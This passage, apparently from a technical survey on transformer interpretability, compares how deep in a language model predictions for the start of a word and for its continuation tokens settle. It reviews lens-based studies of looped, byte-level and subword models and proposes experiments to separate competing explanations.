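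Ouro's logit lens accuracy rises towards the end of each loop, then drops in the early layers of the next loop before rising again. The early layers seem to turn a state that is nearly ready for output back into one that the middle layers can use. This fits the idea that the middle and final layers need information in different forms.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a similar repetition with another method. In Ouro 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, the Jacobian lens showed four middle bands, one per loop, but only after the researchers fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. A single lens fitted to the final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops, although meaningful content was present from the second loop onward. Noise in the early layers of an ordinary model could likewise mean that the lens is fitted to a layer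 too far ahead.

Huginn-0125, which repeats four layers between a short beginning and a short end, is an exception in both studies. Blayney and colleagues found that its attention pattern didn't match any ordinary model they knew of. They attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents the extremely large values that mark the compression phase in other models. Wang and Reid found that its lens content stayed flat across all sixteen repetitions, then changed once at the final layers. Huginn can still predict text, so a language model can work without repeated or sharply divided middle stages.

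## Predicting the start of a word and predicting the rest of it

Averages over all tokens can hide differences between kinds of token, such as word-initial and continuation tokens. After "I was a", thousands of words could follow. Once "␣mat" is the last token, only a few continuations make sense, and "ron" is one of them. There are four main reasons why a model might handle the two predictions differently:

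- Continuations are less uncertain, and easy predictions settle early whatever kind of token they concern.
- The model chooses a whole word before it predicts the first piece, so the first piece needs extra layers and the rest follows from that choice.
- Continuations depend mostly on nearby letters and word pieces, while the start of a word depends on the wider context.
- Deciding whether the word has ended is a separate computation, needed after every token that could be the last of a word.

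More than one of these can be true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Depth when surprisal is equal | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Less uncertainty | No difference | The same components matter for both kinds of token |
| Whole word chosen in advance | First pieces of split words settle later than single-token words | Changing the state before the word also changes its later pieces |
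| Local patterns | Continuations settle earlier | Hiding distant text harms continuations less |
| Separate end-of-word decision | Predictions settle later after "␣mark", which could be complete, than after "␣kitch", which can't | Some components change the probability that the word has ended, but not which continuation leads |

On paper, the end-of-word decision is easy to separate from the rest. If $B(x)$ is the total probability of the tokens that would end the word after text $x$, the surprisal of a continuation token $v$ has two parts:

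$$-\log_2 p(v\mid x)=-\log_2\big(1-B(x)\big)-\log_2\frac{p(v\mid x)}{1-B(x)}$$

In the invented example "She saw the mark", $B$ is 0.60 and "er" has a probability of 0.25. The surprisal of "er" is 2 bits, of which 1.32 come from the word continuing and 0.68 from the choice of "er" over other continuations.

Any distribution can be split this way, so the formula doesn't show that a model computes the two parts separately. One partition neuron in GPT-2 Medium is weak evidence that this model might. It makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and all others less likely, which would change $B$ but mostly preserve the ranking within each group. The neuron's grouping doesn't match the split exactly, because a full stop also ends a word but has no leading space.

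### The depth of multi-token answers

Gupta and colleagues measured how deep in the network each token of a factual answer appears. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which should give "New York City". For tokens of correct answers, they recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the token at the top. The averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, were approximately:

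| Token | Layer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token answer | 15 | 1,397 |
| First of three tokens | 27 | 409 |
| Second of three tokens | 20 | 846 |
| Third of three tokens | 12 | 924 |

In Llama 3 8B, single-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 20, and the first tokens of longer answers did so around layer 25. The pattern was similar when the researchers recorded the last time a token became the top prediction. They suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers because the model must also anticipate the tokens that follow.

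The study doesn't separate tokens that continue a word from other later tokens in an answer. In "New York City", every token begins a word. "␣York" is easy to predict after "␣New" for much the same reason that "ron" is easy to predict after "␣mat", but only "ron" continues a word. Another example in the paper, "Washington D.C.", has five tokens, including single letters and full stops. The results therefore show that later tokens of an answer appear earlier in the network, whether or not they continue a word.

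The single-token answers are also probably more often common names, such as those of large countries, because tokenizers keep frequent strings whole. That could explain part of the gap between layers 15 and 27.

The number of prompts also changes with the token's position, so the three averages for long answers cover different facts. This probably doesn't explain the order. If the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens, the later positions would include facts that the model couldn't have recalled unaided, which should make those tokens appear in later layers, not earlier ones.

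The tuned lens could exaggerate the drop, because its trained maps can themselves learn common pairs such as "New York". Gupta and colleagues also counted how often the top token at each layer matched the final prediction, and later tokens again matched at earlier layers. But they used the same lens, so this isn't an independent check.

Wrong answers complicate the explanation based on anticipation. Gupta and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5, to mark where each wrong factual answer ended. The second token of a two-token answer and the third token of a three-token answer still appeared at earlier layers than the first token. But the first token of a long answer no longer appeared at a later layer than a single-token answer. If preparing several tokens takes extra layers, it should do so for wrong answers too. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that recalling a wrong fact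 takes less computation.

Their results for parts of speech say little about continuation tokens, because the passages in that experiment ended at word boundaries.

### How uncertainty changes within a word

The first letter of a word is much harder to predict than later letters. *The predictability of letters in written english* (2007) estimates that the first letter has four to five times as much entropy as a letter deep inside the word. In *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate*, entropy falls from about 4 bits at the first letter to 0.6–0.7 bits at the fifth, then stays nearly constant up to the sixteenth.

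Language models that read characters or bytes show the same pattern. In a test passage, the transformer in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018) was most uncertain at the first character of a word and became less uncertain with each character after it.

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) used a byte model's entropy to guess where the Llama 2 tokenizer would start a token. For tokens with a leading space, the first byte after the space counted as the start. Entropy was higher at a random token start than at a random other byte about 83% of the time. These starts include tokens that continue a word, so uncertainty also tends to rise where the tokenizer splits a word.

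The fall in entropy from letter to letter therefore doesn't carry over directly to tokens. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, compared two models with a billion parameters, one that predicts bytes and one that predicts subword tokens. They divided each token's surprisal by its length in bytes and calculated what share of the text was easy or hard:

| Surprisal per byte | Byte model | Subword model |
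|---|---|---|
| At most 0.001 bits | 23.3% | 1.5% |
| At most 0.1 bits | 56.6% | 16.3% |
| More than 4 bits | 7.4% | 2.4% |

When the researchers averaged the byte model's surprisal over the spans of subword tokens, most of the difference disappeared. They also proved that any reversible tokenizer preserves the total entropy of a text and can only redistribute it, usually by joining a hard-to-predict byte to the easy ones that follow.

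Suppose the letters of "matron" have surprisals of 4, 1.5, 1, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, for a total of 8. With the split "␣mat" + "ron", the first piece has a surprisal of 6.5 bits and the continuation 1.5. With "␣m" + "atron", each piece has 4 bits. The continuation is much easier to predict than the first piece under the first split and equally hard under the second, although the word and its total surprisal are the same.

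Continuations in ordinary tokenization still carry some uncertainty. If $W$ is the next word and $T_1,T_2,\dots$ are its tokens, then

$$H(W)=H(T_1)+H(T_2,T_3,\dots\mid T_1)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty remaining after the first token. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) estimates whole-word entropy by letting a model generate tokens until it reaches a space. On the Natural Stories texts, this estimate was consistently higher than first-token entropy. The relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, probably because nouns and adjectives are more often split into several tokens. Comparing continuations with word starts therefore partly involves comparing different kinds of words, such as rare nouns and prepositions like "of".

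### Exit depth within a word

The most direct evidence on depth comes from Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*. They applied the output matrix of Llama 2 chat models to every layer and found the earliest layer whose top token matched the final output. In translation across ten language pairs, that layer was on average 23.5 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25.5 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In several languages, the first token of a word tended to need more layers than the tokens that continued it.

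Unlike the study of factual answers, this result separates tokens that start a word from tokens that continue one. But it fits all four explanations, since continuations also tend to be easier to predict. It also measures the first match rather than saturation.

Wang and colleagues found that a 16-layer byte model with 200 million parameters chose the same next byte as the 28-layer model with a billion parameters 90.6% of the time. A similar pair of subword models agreed on 74.1% of tokens. With even smaller 8-layer models, the figures were 84.6% and 62.0%. Agreement was highest on the bytes with the lowest surprisal. This suggests indirectly that many bytes inside words don't need a large model, but the small models differ from the large ones in more than depth.

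Other measurements of depth don't separate the start of a word from the rest. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) used the logit lens on Qwen3-0.6B and scored each multi-token word by its worst-ranked piece at each layer. On average, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 of 28 and proper nouns at layer 27.9. Some of this gap may come from tokenization, because proper nouns have more pieces on average and one late piece makes the whole word late. The token classes in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* don't distinguish the start of a word from the rest either.

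Some language models are designed to use more computation where the text is harder to predict. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model that groups bytes into patches and runs its largest network once per patch. A small byte model estimates the entropy of the next byte, and a new patch starts where that entropy is high. The large network therefore runs less often inside predictable words.

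But low uncertainty doesn't always mean that little computation is needed. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) studies numbers in mathematical text. After a dollar sign, the next byte is almost certainly a digit, so its entropy is at most about $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, even if the model has to calculate which digit it is. When only 10% of bytes could start a patch, the entropy rule started one at 0% of the values after a dollar sign and 19% of those after "=". Replacing "=" with "is" raised the 19% to 66%.

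Vera Zúñiga then trained small models to start patches after byte pairs that often precede new values. At 50 million parameters, these models got computed results exactly right 36.8 percentage points more often than models that used entropy to decide where patches start. The advantage was specific to such cases, since no tested rule beat entropy in more than one of six kinds of text.

Predicting the rest of a word could also be hard even when few continuations are plausible. After "␣mat", for example, the only plausible continuations may be "ron" and "inee", so the uncertainty is at most one bit, but the model still has to work out whether the sentence is about a hospital or a theatre.

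### Whether the model chooses a word in advance

A model doesn't need to choose a word to predict its first piece. If the previous word is certain to have ended, the probability of a first piece $t_1$ after context $c$ is the sum over all the words that begin with it:

$$p(t_1\mid c)=\sum_{w\ \text{beginning with}\ t_1}p(w\mid c)$$

Suppose "nurse" is a single token with a probability of 0.15, while "matron" and "matriarch" each have a probability of 0.10 and both start with the token "␣mat". Then "␣mat" has a probability of 0.20 and is the most probable first token, although "nurse" is the most probable word. The model has to add up the support for both words, and it can choose between them at the next position.

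Several studies nevertheless find information about later tokens. *Future Lens* (2023) introduced methods for predicting a model's output several tokens ahead from the state at one layer and position. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applied this approach to the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of a word the model has not yet produced.

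Kim and Lee trained a classifier on token embeddings to distinguish initial vowel sounds from initial consonant sounds. The training tokens were words whose first letter matched their first sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and the test tokens were exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". The classifier was right for all 41 exceptions in Llama 3.2 3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5 3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma 3 1B. They then created 500 artificial token embeddings, put each in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate, and moved it along the classifier's direction. As the artificial word became more vowel-like, all three models shifted from "a" to "an".

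Experiments with Future Lens and a reversed version of its mapping found that the first token of the word after an article can be predicted from the hidden state before the article, and that the model uses the sound of that predicted token to choose the article. This is good evidence that models can prepare a word before outputting it. But choosing "an" requires only the word's first sound, so the prediction need not include its later tokens. In the translation task, the Chinese sentence also determined the noun, which makes the noun easier to predict early than in open-ended text.

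Extensions of the Jacobian lens test whether states represent whole words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a "template lens" that covers about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers ran the model on these passages, averaged its states just before the word would appear, and adjusted the average to distinguish it from the averages for other words. In one transcript, the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black", while the template lens showed "blackmail".

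Whole-word vectors also affected the model's answers. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" one, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens directions that correspond to the names' first pieces, "tch" and "beeth", could not produce this change.

The averages come from the position where a model predicts a word's first token. Passages that lead to "blackmail" probably mention threats and secrets, so the vector may represent the topic as well as the word, and it doesn't prove that the model has already chosen the word. The lens was also an unreliable guide to the next word. In the final layer, its top ten included the word the model went on to produce only 67% of the time.

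Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, start from the concept fragments that a lens shows. If the Jacobian lens shows "black", their method has the model complete it into candidates such as "black hole". For each candidate, the method builds a vector from the model's states in a run that mentions that candidate, then compares the vector with the original state. They tested five models on 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept several tokens long. The correct concept was among the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidate list, the figure rose to 80.2–98.8%, depending on the model and lens.

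In a separate test, the models received the prompt and the concept's correct first token, and produced all the remaining tokens correctly 89.9% of the time. This shows that the remaining tokens are usually easy to infer once the first is given, but it doesn't show that the earlier state contained them. The high rankings are better evidence that the models represent the whole concept. In both studies, however, the concepts were mostly intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, and a model might represent these as wholes without representing the next word it produces that way.

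A reader trained to predict later tokens can also guess them from the next token. If a state favours "␣New" as the next token, the reader can predict "␣York" after it because the two often occur together. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) shows how closely the two predictions are linked. It compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version that had extra training to predict the next token from early layers. At every intermediate layer, the second model's states predicted the next token better, by up to 22 percentage points. They also predicted the tokens two and three places ahead better, with one exception on a coding test, though the advantage shrank with distance.

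*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses artificial grammars and path-finding problems to measure how much the processing of a prompt has in common with the states that later produce each token. The researchers think that the model may work on the last step of a path-finding problem before it produces any output. Such tasks reward planning more than ordinary sentences do, and the results don't show whether a model plans the pieces of a word.

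None of these tests compares words that share a first piece and fit the same topic. That comparison would show whether the state before "␣mat" distinguishes "matron" from "matriarch".

### Different depth and different mechanism

Even if predictions for the start of a word and the rest of it reliably settled at different layers, the model could still be using the same mechanism for both, since an easy token may just need less of the same computation. Two predictions could also settle at the same layer through different mechanisms, such as an attention head copying a token from earlier text and MLPs retrieving a fact.

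The patching experiments by Busigin and Pinter show how models assemble word pieces already in the input, but not how they predict the next piece. Slow assembly could delay predictions of both a word's next piece and the next word, so a fair comparison has to match positions by how much assembly they require.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence of a shared mechanism in byte models. They had the billion-parameter model copy strings of six five-letter words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated near the ends of the original words, and the model attended to the same position for several successive bytes of the copy. It may therefore use some of the same information to predict the start of a word and the rest of it, at least when copying.

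In another experiment, 7 of the model's 28 layers ran on averages over groups of about four neighbouring bytes. Accuracy on several tests stayed close to normal, but the same change badly harmed the subword model. These layers apparently don't need a separate state for every byte in the prompt. However, each generated byte kept its own state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can predict continuations without those layers.

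### An experiment to separate the explanations

No study seems to have compared word-initial and continuation tokens of equal surprisal. A decisive experiment would begin with that comparison, using only tokens that the model predicts correctly. For each token $i$, researchers would measure a settling depth $D_i$ and fit

$$D_i=\beta_0+\beta_1C_i+\beta_2s_i+\beta_3s_i^{0}+\beta_4\log f_i+\varepsilon_i$$

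Here $C_i$ is 1 for a continuation token and 0 for a word-initial one, $s_i$ is the final surprisal, $s_i^{0}$ is the surprisal the lens gives before the first layer, $f_i$ is the token's frequency, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. If $\beta_1$ is clearly negative, continuations settle earlier than equally surprising word starts. If it is close to zero, lower uncertainty is probably enough to explain the raw difference. The researchers should repeat the analysis with several lenses and settling measures, and match the tokens on sentence position and the number of pieces to assemble.

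The sample should include many predictable word starts, such as "␣York" after "␣New". If "␣York" behaves like "ron" after "␣mat", the behavior depends on a strong link to the previous token rather than on the word boundary.

The next step is to split the same word in different ways in the same sentence, for example "␣mat" + "ron" and "␣m" + "atron". This keeps the sentence, meaning and whole-word frequency the same but changes how the surprisal is divided between the pieces. If only uncertainty matters, the layer at which the prediction of each piece settles should follow that piece's surprisal. If position within the word also matters, "atron" should settle earlier than a first piece with the same surprisal.

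Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words artificially, but models can predict poorly when a word is split in an unfamiliar way. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), which concerns communication aids that predict text letter by letter, gives the example of "yesterday". When the model had to continue from the tokens of the unfinished word, it gave the next letter, "r", a probability of only 0.0047. The paper's method avoids this by removing those tokens and letting the model generate the beginning of the word again.

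That solution doesn't work here, because the experiment needs to control the split. Some natural spelling variants split differently, but they change other things too. Feucht and colleagues note that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, but the lower-case spelling is unusual. It would be cleaner to train a small model on text where each word appears split in several random ways, so that no split is unfamiliar. The researchers could repeat the other tests on an ordinary model with its usual tokens.

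Patching would then test the mechanism. Suppose a tokenizer produces "␣mat" + "ron" and "␣mat" + "inee". The target sentence is "The hospital hired a new mat", and the source sentence is "The theatre announced a new mat". The researchers would copy states from the source into the target and measure the logit of "inee" minus that of "ron" at "␣mat":

| Position of the patch | What a shift towards "inee" would show |
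|---|---|
| "new", before the first piece | The state before the word has information that the continuation later uses |
| The earlier words, with the states at "new" kept unchanged | The continuation also draws on the wider context directly |
| "␣mat", before the continuation | The state at this layer is enough to change the continuation |

The patch at "new" needs a control for topic. A sentence such as "The theatre hired a new", which should lead to "director", is about a theatre but not a matinee. If patching in its state at "new" shifts the prediction towards "inee" just as much, the patch has transferred the topic rather than a chosen word. The patch also has to be tried on the states after several layers, because attention at "␣mat" can use a state from "new" only in a higher layer. A patch near the output would therefore have little effect even if the model had chosen the word.

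To compare the start of a word with its continuation, the researchers would also patch "new" between sentences that lead to different first pieces, such as "␣mat" and "␣nurse". They would choose examples where the first pieces have the same surprisal as the continuations and the same lead over competing tokens. They could then measure which heads and MLPs contribute to each prediction. If word starts and continuations shared clearly fewer of these components than two random halves of the word starts did, that would be evidence of different mechanisms, even if both kinds of prediction settled at the same depth.

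The end-of-word prediction needs its own measure because Oh and Schuler show that ordinary token probabilities mix it with the choice of the next word. The researchers would use pairs of sentences in which "␣mark" is complete in one and continues as "marker" or "markings" in the other. After patching a component at "␣mark", they would record the change in $\log\frac{B}{1-B}$ and the change in the logit of "er" minus that of "ings". If some components consistently change only the first quantity and others only the second, the model uses separate computations to predict whether the word has ended and how it would continue. If the same components change both, one computation probably makes both predictions.
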